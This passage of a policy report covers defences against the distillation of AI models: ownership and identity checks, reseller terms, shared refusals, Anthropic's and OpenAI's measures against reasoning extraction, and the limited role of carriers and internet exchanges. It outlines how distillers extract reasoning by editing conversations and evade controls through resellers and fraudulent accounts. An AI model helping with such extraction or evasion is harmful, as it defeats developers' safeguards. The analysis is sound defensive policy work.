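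The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google were serving Singapore units of Chinese companies. Such a unit has a real Singapore address, so it can honestly pass a location test. Anthropic would turn it away, but it could then buy a competing model of similar quality. It could also get Claude itself if Anthropic checked ownership but a cloud platform selling Claude checked only location. Everyone who sells a given model therefore has to apply the same eligibility test.

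An ownership test guards against a subsidiary passing its access, or the answers it collects, to its parent, which the seller has no way to see. But most subsidiaries want a model for ordinary work, and the test excludes them too. For example, it excludes a Chinese retailer's Singapore office that uses Claude to answer customers' emails, even though the office isn't distilling the model.

Another objection is the cost of checking ownership. A data centre that checks who owns a customer renting 758 chips is protecting a contract worth millions of dollars a year, whereas a model seller would have to run the same check on someone spending perhaps $50 a month. Checking only large accounts would cost less, but it would have missed most of the 24,000 accounts, which were individually small. A seller would do better to look first for accounts that behave as a group, add up their use, and then demand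 proof of ownership from the group.

### Proof of identity

Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. Distillers presumably chose these arrangements because applicants get favourable terms by claiming an affiliation, which is easier to invent than a company with audited accounts.

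Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to restrict the number of paid accounts on a single device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This makes it more expensive for one person to hold extra accounts, but it does not establish who the customer is. A check that OpenAI introduced in April 2025 comes closer to real verification. It required a government identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through its API, and accepted each document for only one organisation every 90 days. A network of 15,000 accounts verified this way would need 15,000 different documents.

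Developers can also reserve their most sensitive capabilities for vetted customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone eligible for Claude can buy it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Applicants with a legitimate need give up some privacy in exchange for answers that Fable would refuse, and Anthropic can keep strict safeguards for everyone else. There are also few enough applicants for a person to review each one, which would be infeasible for the general public.

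A programme like this protects a capability only as well as the least careful seller does. If a cloud platform also sells the restricted version, it has to check applicants against the developer's list of approved organisations or examine them itself to the same standard. In their ordinary checks, Bedrock and Vertex AI authenticate accounts but, as Ansari found, stop short of full customer verification. The unauthorised resellers in Anthropic's report had accounts on cloud platforms as well as with Anthropic, so neither set of checks had kept them out. A platform may well examine applicants for a restricted model more carefully than ordinary customers, but a developer that relies on this should require it in the contract and test whether the platform does it.

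### Terms for resellers

A developer's rule applies to a reseller's customers only if the reseller agrees to impose it. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November require approval for intermediaries that provide access to its models, and that they restrict the use of its models and their outputs to train substitutes.

A developer can set conditions when it approves a reseller, and the distillation campaigns suggest what these should be. The reseller should apply the developer's eligibility test, keep the evidence, and label each customer's requests separately. It should also pass the same conditions on to any reseller that buys from it, and close an account within a fixed time when the developer asks.

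Conditions should also cover what happens to stored conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may find direct attacks fairly simple to stop but will find it much harder to deal with laboratories that buy other people's conversations. These laboratories never open an account, so an eligibility test would not catch them.

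A duty to obtain approval for resale makes it easier for developers to close resellers' accounts, even though the resellers in these campaigns were already breaking the developers' terms and would ignore new ones. A developer can close the accounts because nobody approved the resale. It doesn't have to show that a reseller's customer was distilling the model, which is difficult when the reseller mixes all its customers' traffic.

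Closing accounts on those grounds also affects other people. On 8 November, 机器之心 collected social-media complaints from users who said OpenAI had closed large numbers of accounts, including theirs. Many had resold or shared access, but some said they had only used the service themselves. OpenAI had not commented, so the number of mistakes is unknown.

### Passing on a refusal

When one seller refuses a customer, the others need information they can match against their own records to recognize that customer. An account number from Bedrock does not identify a customer on Vertex AI, but both services may have records of the same payment method, company owner or group of machines from which many accounts connect. Anthropic says it shares such technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, though it has not published a list of them.

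The message should also give the reason for the refusal and how sure the seller is of it. A second seller can check whether a company has a Chinese parent, but a finding of distillation is a judgement about the customer's behaviour. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the leading developers' industry body, warns that detection is difficult because people also use each of the common methods of extracting reasoning for harmless purposes. For example, a researcher who studies how models reason may send requests that look much like a distiller's.

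When sellers copy one another's refusals, they also copy any mistakes. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for supposed cyber abuse and restored with an apology 11 days later. If three other sellers had acted on that closure, the researcher would have lost access to all four and might have had to appeal to each. A shared rule therefore needs a way to send corrections to every seller that received the original notice, and a date after which an unconfirmed suspicion lapses.

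It also needs a deadline. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 accounts with each of three sellers, and each account sends 100 requests a day. One seller discovers the network and immediately closes its accounts. If the other two find out from a weekly list, the remaining 2,000 accounts can send 1.4 million more requests, about nine times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. If they find out within two hours, those accounts can send under 17,000.

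A single company can realistically aim to close an account within two hours of the start of an attack. Anthropic has closed some accounts faster than that, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report. Distillers can also move fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. To act quickly but fairly, sellers could suspend matched accounts immediately and close them permanently only after somebody has reviewed the evidence. The notice should describe the customer and every account linked to it, because a list of closed accounts is out of date as soon as the customer opens new ones.

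### What Anthropic and OpenAI achieved on their own

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same estimate as a number of reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

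The methods mostly restrict what an account can do once it is open. One limit stops customers from altering the earlier part of a conversation around Claude's reasoning. Making such changes is useful to some developers but is also a common way to extract the reasoning. On models released up to Haiku 5.5, Anthropic applied the limit only to new accounts, then extended it to every account that uses its programming interface with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The control therefore had what the first section calls incomplete coverage, even inside one company. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that recognise and block extraction attempts. They reportedly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand by mistake. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

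OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's internal tests, six AI models tried to extract protected reasoning. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. An attacker who previously needed about two attempts for each success would now need about 500. If the attacker has to pay for failures and risks losing an account with every attempt, this may make extraction uneconomic.

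OpenAI's result is a success rate in tests that it designed, so it does not directly measure how much real attackers took. Anthropic's result is an estimate of what real attackers took, but it presumably leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to notice. Both results concern reasoning, and a distiller can still train on the summaries and final answers that every customer sees.

许 describes an experiment that helps gauge how much this matters. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, then gave both SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. The first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison with cybersecurity tests, and that the model trained on exact reasoning generally did better there too. Protecting the reasoning takes away a valuable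 part of what distillers want. But 71.8% is still a respectable score, and we can't tell how much of it came from Claude without knowing what the same model scored before distillation.

新智元 reports that OpenAI also closes whole networks of linked accounts, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These counts measure effort more than success, because a network that replaces its accounts within hours raises the count without losing much access.

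The three agencies recommend another measure that a company can take alone, which is to subtly alter the model's answers when it suspects distillation, so that they are less useful as training data. A distiller who is refused knows to try elsewhere, but may keep paying for slightly degraded answers. According to the advisory, however, the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. Innocent customers are less likely to check, so a hospital that receives subtly worse answers by mistake may never find out, whereas a researcher whose account OpenAI closes knows about it and can appeal. Of all the measures discussed here, this one seems the least suitable for automatic sharing between sellers.

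The defences also forced some developers to rewrite software that relied on editing conversations, and the classifiers wrongly block some legitimate customers' requests. The largest cost is lost sales. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. The company acknowledges that distillers are paying customers, so a seller that does nothing keeps their money and saves its engineers' time.

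### What sharing has added

Developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Claw Times, Bloomberg reported on 6 April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun to exchange information through the Forum to detect and block distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had already said in February that it was sharing indicators with other laboratories and with cloud providers.

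The companies appear to share patterns of attack, much as security teams do for other kinds of intrusion. They have kept this sharing limited, partly because they are unsure what competition law allows, according to The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a dedicated centre for this sharing. The three agencies now want it to include cloud platforms and aggregators as well as developers. That would fill an important gap, because the three companies in the April report are all developers, although Google also runs a cloud platform. Aggregators matter too because they can often connect a customer's requests to several models.

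No participant has published a measurement of what the sharing achieves. The clearest public evidence of a benefit is in Anthropic's February report, where other companies' observations helped confirm who was behind some of the campaigns. This does not show that a warning from one company led another to stop an attack. Sharing did not prevent the campaign against OpenAI, which began about three months after Bloomberg's report and grew to more than 15,000 accounts. It may have helped OpenAI find the campaign sooner, but OpenAI has not said so. Anthropic attributes its 90 to 99% reduction to its own methods, and no published evidence shows that sharing contributed.

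The same estimate may also overstate the benefit to the industry. Anthropic warns that distillers will turn to less protected models unless other developers and platforms act. Suppose one developer's defences cut the data a laboratory takes from it from 100 units to 5, and the laboratory then takes 60 more units from a competitor. The developer can truthfully report a 95% reduction, but the laboratory has lost only 35% of its data. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His argument depends on detection improving at every seller of a good model.

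Companies could measure the effect of sharing warnings with fairly little effort. Each could record how many accounts it closed because of another company's warning, how long the warning took to arrive, and how many of those accounts it had already found itself. They could also report whether traffic from a refused network rose at other sellers in the following days. Sellers would need to identify the network in the same way for these counts to be comparable, which is difficult when an aggregator has removed the customer's name.

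## Deciding what to ask of carriers and internet exchanges

A model seller or cloud provider refuses a customer by closing an account. Carriers and internet exchanges have no account for the person using a model, and they lack the information to block a particular company's access to it. They can instead contribute by keeping accurate records of which network uses which internet addresses, as many already do.

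### What a carrier can learn from traffic volumes

Carriers can see few things in encrypted traffic, but one of them, volume, can reveal whether many people share an IP address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this using only the number of requests an address sends each hour. People sleep at night, and in a large group individual habits average out, so the hourly counts from a shared address follow a smooth daily curve.

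The method uses Fourier analysis to split the counts into regular waves, checks that the strongest wave repeats every 24 hours, and rebuilds the curve from the three strongest. If the rebuilt curve accounts for more than 70% of the variation in the original, Hsu and colleagues class the address as "massively shared". When they combined the traffic of American home connections, groups of 75 subscribers consistently passed the test.

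A carrier that applied this method might pick out the server through which a reseller forwards its customers' questions, but it would also pick out office gateways and mobile networks. The carrier would not learn who the users were or what they asked, and a laboratory that hid its requests among those of thousands of other customers would probably not change the curve enough to stand out.

### Signing and checking routes

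Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass this on. The original routing system does not stop a network from announcing somebody else's block, by mistake or on purpose, and receiving traffic meant for the real holder. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) was designed to detect these false announcements.

Suppose a hospital holds the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, written 203.0.113.0/24, and its network has the number 64500. One of the five regional registries that hand out addresses certifies that the hospital holds the block. The hospital then signs a route origin authorization (ROA), a step called route signing. The ROA lists the block, the network allowed to announce it, and the smallest piece that network may divide it into.

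Other networks download all such records, check the signatures, and compare each announcement they receive with the records that cover its addresses. This is route validation, and it has three possible outcomes. If the hospital allows no division of its block, they look like this:

| Announcement | Comparison with the records | Outcome | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.0/24 from network 64500 | Block and network match | Valid | Accept |
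| 203.0.113.0/24 from network 64511 | Wrong network | Invalid | Reject |
| 203.0.113.0/25 (half the block) from network 64500 | Piece too small | Invalid | Reject |
| 198.51.100.0/24 from network 64511 | No record covers these addresses | Not found | Accept |

The limit on size matters because routers follow the most specific announcement. Without it, a hijacker could announce half the block, name the hospital's network as the origin, and draw traffic away from the hospital.

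*A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 60% of address blocks have a signed record. Networks normally accept routes in the "not found" class, because rejecting them would cut off the remaining two-fifths or so. A hijacker can therefore still target an unsigned block. Validation checks only the network at the end of the route, so a hijacker can also pass by announcing the whole block and falsely claiming a path to network 64500.

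For AI access, route validation is most useful where a host checks users partly by their IP addresses. A developer might let a hospital use a restricted model only with a password and from the hospital's own addresses. Someone who stole a password and hijacked the hospital's address block could pass both checks, because the model's answers would follow the false route back to the hijacker. This attack becomes much harder if the host's network and its carriers reject invalid routes.

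The record used in route validation contains no country, owner's nationality or purpose. A Chinese company's Singapore office has a valid route when it connects through a Singapore carrier, and so does a customer in Shenzhen who connects through a rented server in Singapore. Hosts usually estimate location from commercial databases of IP addresses. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) points out that these databases can be unreliable for addresses that are shared or frequently reassigned. Route validation does not correct them. The distillers of 2026 used fraudulent accounts and resellers over ordinary routes, so they did not need to hijack any.

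### Checking the sender's address

Every data packet carries a sender's address, which the sending machine fills in itself. Source address validation (SAV) checks whether that address is plausible. If a carrier has assigned 203.0.113.7 to a subscriber's line, and a packet arrives from that line with the sender address 198.51.100.20, the carrier's router drops it. This is outbound validation, which stops packets with false sender addresses from leaving the network. Inbound validation stops such packets from entering, for example when one arrives from outside with one of the network's own addresses as the sender.

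The check works best close to the subscriber, where the carrier knows which address belongs to which line. Further into the network, a router may be able to check only that the sender's address falls within a large block. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of the outbound filtering located in January 2026 measurements took place within two steps of the sender. Much of it was still coarse. About 17% of the filters worked on blocks of 65,536 addresses, so a machine behind one of them could use any of the other 65,535 addresses in its block.

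Wang and colleagues found consistent outbound validation in only 11.0% of the networks they tested under IPv4, the older addressing system, but in 80.5% under IPv6. The difference is partly due to their methods. For IPv6 they relied on volunteers who ran a test program inside their own networks. For IPv4 they also used remote tests, at least one of which can detect that validation is missing but can't confirm that it is present. The IPv4 figure is therefore probably too low for networks in general. Even so, 2,272 IPv4 networks showed no outbound validation in any test, so an agreement that required it would mean new work for many carriers. MANRS, the routing-security scheme, only recommends it, and according to Wang and colleagues, just 1.6% of the networks on the internet take part in MANRS.

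Source address validation would do little to control access to models, because anyone using a hosted model has to receive replies. The server responds to the sender's address before it accepts a question, so if the address is false, the response goes to somebody else and the connection never opens. False addresses are useful mainly for attacks that need no reply, such as flooding a server with traffic. Validation helps a model host stay online and trace such floods, but it would not have stopped any of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found, since they all had to receive answers.

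### Filtering at an exchange's route server

If 200 networks meet at an exchange and each wants to swap routes with all the others, they need 19,900 separate arrangements. Most large exchanges therefore run a route server, a shared system that collects each member's routes and sends them to the others, so each member only has to send its routes once. The traffic itself goes directly from one member to another across the exchange's switch, not through the route server.

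This makes the route server a convenient place for filtering. When the hospital's carrier announces 203.0.113.0/24, the server can check that the announcement is valid under RPKI and that the carrier has registered the hospital as a network it serves. It then passes the route to the other 199 members. If another member announces the same block as its own by mistake, the server marks the route invalid and does not pass it on. This also protects members that have never set up validation, at least from false routes that would have reached them through the server.

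That is unusually good coverage for one operator's effort, and it makes exchanges good partners for any scheme that depends on accurate routes. They are much less useful for refusing access. If an exchange removed a neocloud's routes from its server because the neocloud rented chips to a banned customer, members could still exchange routes with the neocloud directly, or reach it through a carrier that sells connections to the whole internet. The neocloud would pay more for some of its traffic, and its connections might be slightly slower, but the banned customer could still use the chips. Disconnecting the neocloud from the exchange altogether would have much the same result.

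### Blocking addresses

A carrier can also refuse to deliver traffic to an address. This works best when the target, such as an unauthorised reseller's forwarding server, doesn't share its address with anyone else. The carrier's subscribers then can't reach the server directly until the reseller moves it to a new address, which may not take long.

Spain has used address blocking on a large scale against football piracy. In December 2024 a Barcelona court ordered carriers to block addresses linked to pirated broadcasts of LaLiga matches, and the blocks began in February 2025. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a non-profit that measures internet censorship, covers January to June 2026. Volunteers in Spain ran a program that tried to open connections, and OONI compared their results with those from a server in Frankfurt. It then looked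 up which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

During most matches, carriers that blocked between 4 and 20 addresses in an hour made more than 400,000 domains wholly or partly unreachable. Over the five months, about 554,500 domains were affected, 6% of those tested, among them sites of Amnesty International, UNICEF and the Australian Senate. The number of bystanders depended heavily on the hosting company:

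| Host | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 3 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |

Cloudflare and Squarespace place many customers' sites behind a few shared addresses, while Amazon mostly gives customers their own addresses. The number of affected domains doesn't measure how many people were affected, since many of these sites have few Spanish visitors and the blocks usually ended soon after the match. For dates before 4 May, OONI also had to assume that domains used the same addresses as in its first scan. But it could test only some of the blocked addresses, so the true number of affected domains may well be higher.

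Blocking a model service would affect different bystanders. All of a service's customers in a region may connect to the same few addresses, so a carrier that blocked those addresses to stop one company would also cut off every hospital, school and shop among its subscribers that used the service. The carrier could instead block the addresses only on the company's own line, but the company's staff could get around that with a mobile connection or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another server.

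Shared addresses also cause trouble when a host blocks an abusive customer's address. Carriers are short of IPv4 addresses and often put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one. Using a week of logs from a large content delivery network in July 2025, Hsu and colleagues traced over 40% of IPv4 traffic to fewer than 2% of active addresses. A host that blocks one of these addresses to stop one distiller could lock out a neighbourhood. About 14% of the traffic from these massively shared addresses came from cloud providers, mostly from proxy services that relay other people's connections, so a host can't safely assume that traffic from a cloud address is automated.

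Carriers could reduce this harm cheaply by telling hosts which of their addresses many subscribers share. A host could then close the offending account without blocking the address. Engineers published a proposed format for such notices in May 2026, according to Hsu and colleagues, but it is too early to know whether carriers will adopt it.

### What open-internet law allows

In the European Union, the Open Internet Regulation requires companies that sell internet access to "treat all traffic equally". They may block or slow particular services only as far as necessary to comply with EU or national law, including court orders; to protect the security of the network, the services on it and users' equipment; or to deal with exceptional or temporary congestion.

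The first exception covers orders like the Spanish one if they are proportionate and open to legal challenge. It does not cover a carrier that blocks traffic voluntarily to support an AI access agreement. A German carrier that blocked a Malaysian data centre for breaking the American rule of November 2026 could not rely on the exception, because a US regulation is neither EU law nor the law of a member state.

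The security exception is broader, and a developer might argue that it covers distillation because distillation harms a service on the network. But distillers send ordinary requests through ordinary-looking accounts, while the threats listed in the 2020 guidelines of BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, are mainly floods of traffic, false sender addresses, hacking and malicious software. BEREC wants the exceptions read strictly, and warns that carriers could use security as a pretext to get round the regulation. The updated guidelines (BEREC, 2022) clarified the guidance on traffic management but did not change it.

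Source address validation fits the security exception much better. Carriers have to leave it on permanently, which may be allowed even though exceptional measures can last only as long as necessary. In *BEREC clarifies that permanent network security measures may be OK*, Jisc, which runs the British universities' network, interprets BEREC's guidelines as accepting permanent filters against false addresses.

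Exchanges have more freedom than carriers, because BEREC does not apply the equal-treatment rule to the connections between networks. Cloud providers and model hosts don't sell internet access when they rent out chips or models, so the rule doesn't stop them from refusing a customer either. European law therefore lets cloud providers and model hosts, which have the customer's account, decide whether to refuse service, while it restricts carriers, which have only an IP address.

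This may change, because the proposed Digital Networks Act would absorb the regulation into a wider telecoms law. Telecompaper's *Netnod signs joint statement warning of risks* reports that Netnod, a Swedish company that runs internet exchanges, and other organisations have warned that the proposal would weaken net neutrality and disrupt the connections between networks. Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act* reports that mobile operators want the EU to withdraw more of the overlapping rules, including those on net neutrality, while consumer, media and internet-rights groups want the present regulation left alone. The proposal was still before the European Parliament at the end of October, when Stecher (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*, criticised the lead member's report for extending telecoms duties to new kinds of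 companies.

American carriers have fewer federal restrictions. On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's 2024 open internet order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). The order had never taken effect, so the ruling changed little in practice. State laws, including those of California and Washington, still applied as of October 2025 and influenced how carriers behaved nationwide, according to Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025). So a carrier that wanted to block an AI service on its own initiative would need to check state law first.

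The November rule does not require the carriers that handle a data centre's traffic to block anything, because the licence duty Morrison Foerster describes falls on whoever moves the chips.

### Whether networks should enforce access decisions

One argument for asking carriers to enforce access rules is that some hosts refuse to act. LaLiga says its analysts find pirate streams but Cloudflare obstructs its efforts to remove them, according to Mathrubhumi's *La Liga and Cloudflare clash over online football piracy and internet blocking*. A 2023 discussion paper by the EU's intellectual property office, which OONI summarises, accepts that address blocking may be the only practical option against an uncooperative host. It can also be effective, because a small number of servers may support many pirate services. A neocloud that ignores access rules in a country that doesn't enforce them would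 present a similar problem. A national government may have no power over a foreign host, but it can reach most of its population through a handful of carriers.

According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare and La Liga's conflict deepens as piracy legal battle continues*, Cloudflare says it complies with lawful requests to remove material but won't help restrict open access more widely. On this view, the network should carry traffic neutrally, and complaints should go to the host, which can remove one customer without affecting the others.

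The Spanish carriers' record also suggests that networks might enforce a shared rule unevenly. OONI found that Telefónica was among the most consistent, with 144 hourly periods in which it blocked over 400,000 domains. Vodafone's blocks were irregular, and Mas Orange did little blocking until late March. Some of these differences may reflect where OONI had volunteers. But Telefónica is LaLiga's broadcasting partner, so it had a commercial reason to be thorough that its competitors lacked. A carrier that sells AI services might be similarly keen to block a rival's.

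The football case is more favourable to blocking than most AI cases would be. A pirate stream is unlawful whoever watches it, so the carrier doesn't need to know anything about the viewer, whereas a hosted model is lawful for nearly all its customers and the carrier can't identify the few who are barred from using it. The intellectual property office suggested two safeguards, leaving out addresses known to be shared and blocking only during the live event. Spanish carriers mostly kept to the second. That time limit wouldn't help with AI, because a data centre serves its customers around the clock.

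If a laboratory in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, the carriers best placed to block the connection are Chinese and Malaysian, and American or European carriers may never handle the traffic. Where carriers do block connections, users turn to VPNs, and the enforcer then has to pursue the VPN providers too. In February 2026, LaLiga and Telefónica reportedly obtained court orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 websites for users in Spain.

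The neutral position is therefore the better default for AI access. The host has the account, the evidence and the power to refuse one customer at a time. Blocking by carriers is defensible as a last resort, when a court has found the whole service at an address unlawful, the host won't act, and nobody else uses the address. Even then the order should have an expiry date and a quick way for bystanders to complain. The table sorts the possible requests on this basis:

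| Operator | Feasible | Costly | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Sign routes and reject invalid ones; tell hosts which addresses many subscribers share | Validate sender addresses on every line; block an unshared address under a court order | Decide who may use a model; look for distillation in encrypted traffic |
| Internet exchange | Reject invalid routes at the route server; keep members' contact details current | Test whether members filter false sender addresses | Check members' customers; disconnect a member to end one customer's access |
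| Cloud provider or model host | Sign routes for its own addresses; close the account of a refused customer | Find out who is behind a reseller's traffic | Accept a valid route or a local address as proof of identity |

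## Choosing how to bring operators in

Most of the tasks in the table above cost the operator money and mainly help others. A carrier that checks sender addresses protects other networks from floods of false traffic, but remains just as exposed to floods from carriers that don't check. CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, calls the practice "categorically incentive-incompatible".

*SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) describes two further obstacles. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a carrier checks sender addresses, so checking doesn't improve its reputation. Attackers can also continue as long as a few networks let false addresses through. A cloud provider that verifies its customers faces the same obstacles, and also loses revenue from those it turns away.

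### A threshold model

Whether an operator joins a scheme can depend on how many others have joined. In a simple model, it joins when

own benefit + (benefit per member × members already in) + penalty for staying out ≥ cost of joining

Suppose ten operators would face costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 if they joined, and the benefit to each equals the number of operators already in. Without a penalty, the operator with the lowest cost would pay 1 and gain nothing, because nobody else has joined yet. It therefore stays out, and so do the others.

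Suppose that staying out carries a penalty of 1. The operator with the lowest cost joins to avoid it. The next operator has a cost of 2, but it avoids the penalty and gains 1 from the existing member, so it joins too. Each later operator joins for the same reason, up to the tenth, which avoids the penalty and gains 9 from the other members. If earlier joiners added no benefit, the same penalty would bring in only the first operator, and bringing in all ten would take a penalty of 10.

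*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses a case in which members do help one another. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Screening is therefore worth more to each airline as others adopt it, and persuading a few to screen can lead the rest to follow.

Ozment and Schechter applied similar reasoning to internet protocols in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006). If a protocol is worth little until others use it, the first users need some other reason to install it, or a group has to start together. Suppose each member in the example were worth 1.2 to every other member instead of 1. If the six operators with the lowest costs started together, each would gain 6 from the other five, enough to cover even the sixth operator's cost. The seventh would then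 gain 7.2 by joining, and the last three would follow without any penalty.

### Customers who move to the holdouts

An AI access control sends refused customers to the operators that have not joined. Suppose these customers are worth 10 in total profit, shared equally among the operators that still serve them. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, an operator gives up the following amount when it joins:

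| Operators already in | Operators still serving refused customers | Profit each of them earns from these customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.0 |

A penalty of 1 again brings in only one operator. A penalty of 2 brings in six, after which the other four earn 2.5 each and would rather pay the penalty than join. Each new member increases the amount the next one gives up by joining, which reaches 10 for the last holdout. If the four holdouts have enough spare chips, they can serve every customer the six members refuse, so 60% coverage doesn't keep any customer from getting compute.

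Holdouts can profit this way only if they have spare capacity. If a chip shortage kept each holdout from earning more than 2 from these customers, a penalty of 2 would bring in all ten operators.

Chip rental is closest to this second example. Access to models is a mixed case. A developer has its own reason to stop distillers, who copy its product, and warnings about fraudulent accounts become more useful as more sellers send them. Resellers of the same model lose sales when they refuse customers, but have much less to protect. A scheme could share its warnings only with sellers that also refuse customers. Refusing customers would become more expensive as others join, but the warnings would also become more useful. Nobody appears to have published estimates of these costs and benefits for AI, so we can't use the model to work out how large a penalty would be enough.

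### Notices and persuasion

A notice tells an operator about a problem and asks it to act. Sending one costs very little and can work if the operator didn't know about the problem. In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) tried several ways of persuading networks to check sender addresses. They counted 352 blocks of 256 addresses that were repaired and about ten times as many that were not. They reported that notices raised the rate of repair by about half, but without a control group they couldn't know how many networks would have acted anyway.

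Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, tested this with a randomised trial. Every week they scanned the internet for devices, such as home routers, that forward queries without correctly replacing the sender's address. If such a query leaves the network around the device, that network isn't checking source addresses. The scans identified 2,320 operators in 118 countries.

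The researchers kept 345 of these operators as a control group and assigned the other 1,975 to eight treatments. Three were emails to the operator: a plain notice, a notice adding that 75% of operators already check sender addresses, and a notice asking the operator to reciprocate the protection it gets from other networks' checks. For three more, the researchers asked national computer emergency response teams (CERTs) to forward the same three messages. In the seventh, Brazil's NIC.br, which local operators know and trust, wrote to them in Portuguese. The last was a post naming the networks to their peers on a mailing list for network operators.

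The first notices went out on 8 October 2020 and reminders followed two months later. By the end of February 2021 the results were as follows, with the emails and CERT messages combined according to their wording:

| Message | Operators | Apparently fixed | Share | Rate relative to control (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 345 | 112 | 32.5% | |
| Plain notice | 637 | 206 | 32.3% | 0.99 (0.82–1.20) |
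| "Return the favour" | 539 | 175 | 32.5% | 1.00 (0.82–1.22) |
| "75% already do it" | 472 | 150 | 31.8% | 0.97 (0.80–1.19) |

The mailing list did slightly better in Brazil, where operators named on it were more likely than the control group to fix the problem (p = 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05). But outside Brazil, operators whose CERT received the "75%" version did worse than the control group (p = 0.043). Lone and colleagues compared twelve groups with their controls. If no treatment had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%. The researchers discounted both results, but their confidence intervals are still consistent with a modest effect, perhaps raising the share of repairs from 32% to 39%.

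Almost a third of the operators that received no notice also appeared to fix the problem. Some had probably upgraded their routers or heard about it at a conference. Others may only have seemed to fix it, because the faulty device that revealed the problem had been switched off. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the notices with this background rate of apparent fixes.

The researchers then surveyed the operators. Only 32 of them, less than 2%, replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Of those who replied, 90% already knew that their network lacked the check, and 67% said they were responsible for installing it. When asked why they hadn't installed it, 30% said they lacked the technical knowledge, another 30% said they lacked the time, and 18% said they feared downtime or slower service. About 42% planned to install the check,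 33% did not, and the rest were unsure.

The 2020 study by Lone and colleagues examined which kinds of operators fail to check. It covered 334 internet providers that serve most broadband customers in about 60 countries, and found evidence that 250 of them lacked checks in parts of their networks. A regression on those 250 explained about 47% of the variation in how much of each provider's address space was unprotected.

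Larger providers generally had a higher unprotected share, probably because they have more routers to configure. The share was about 27% lower among providers that had signed at least one route than among otherwise similar providers that had signed none. (The paper gives 31%, but this treats a log-scale coefficient as a percentage.) Subscription prices and revenue made no measurable difference, though data on them covered only 182 providers. The statistics can't establish causes, but they suggest that complexity and general attention to security matter more than money.

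A cloud provider has customers to lose, so it would probably be harder to persuade than these carriers. A general appeal to verify customers is therefore unlikely to achieve much. The trial is less relevant to warnings about a particular fraudulent customer, because these give the operator information it doesn't have and may save it money.

### Voluntary codes

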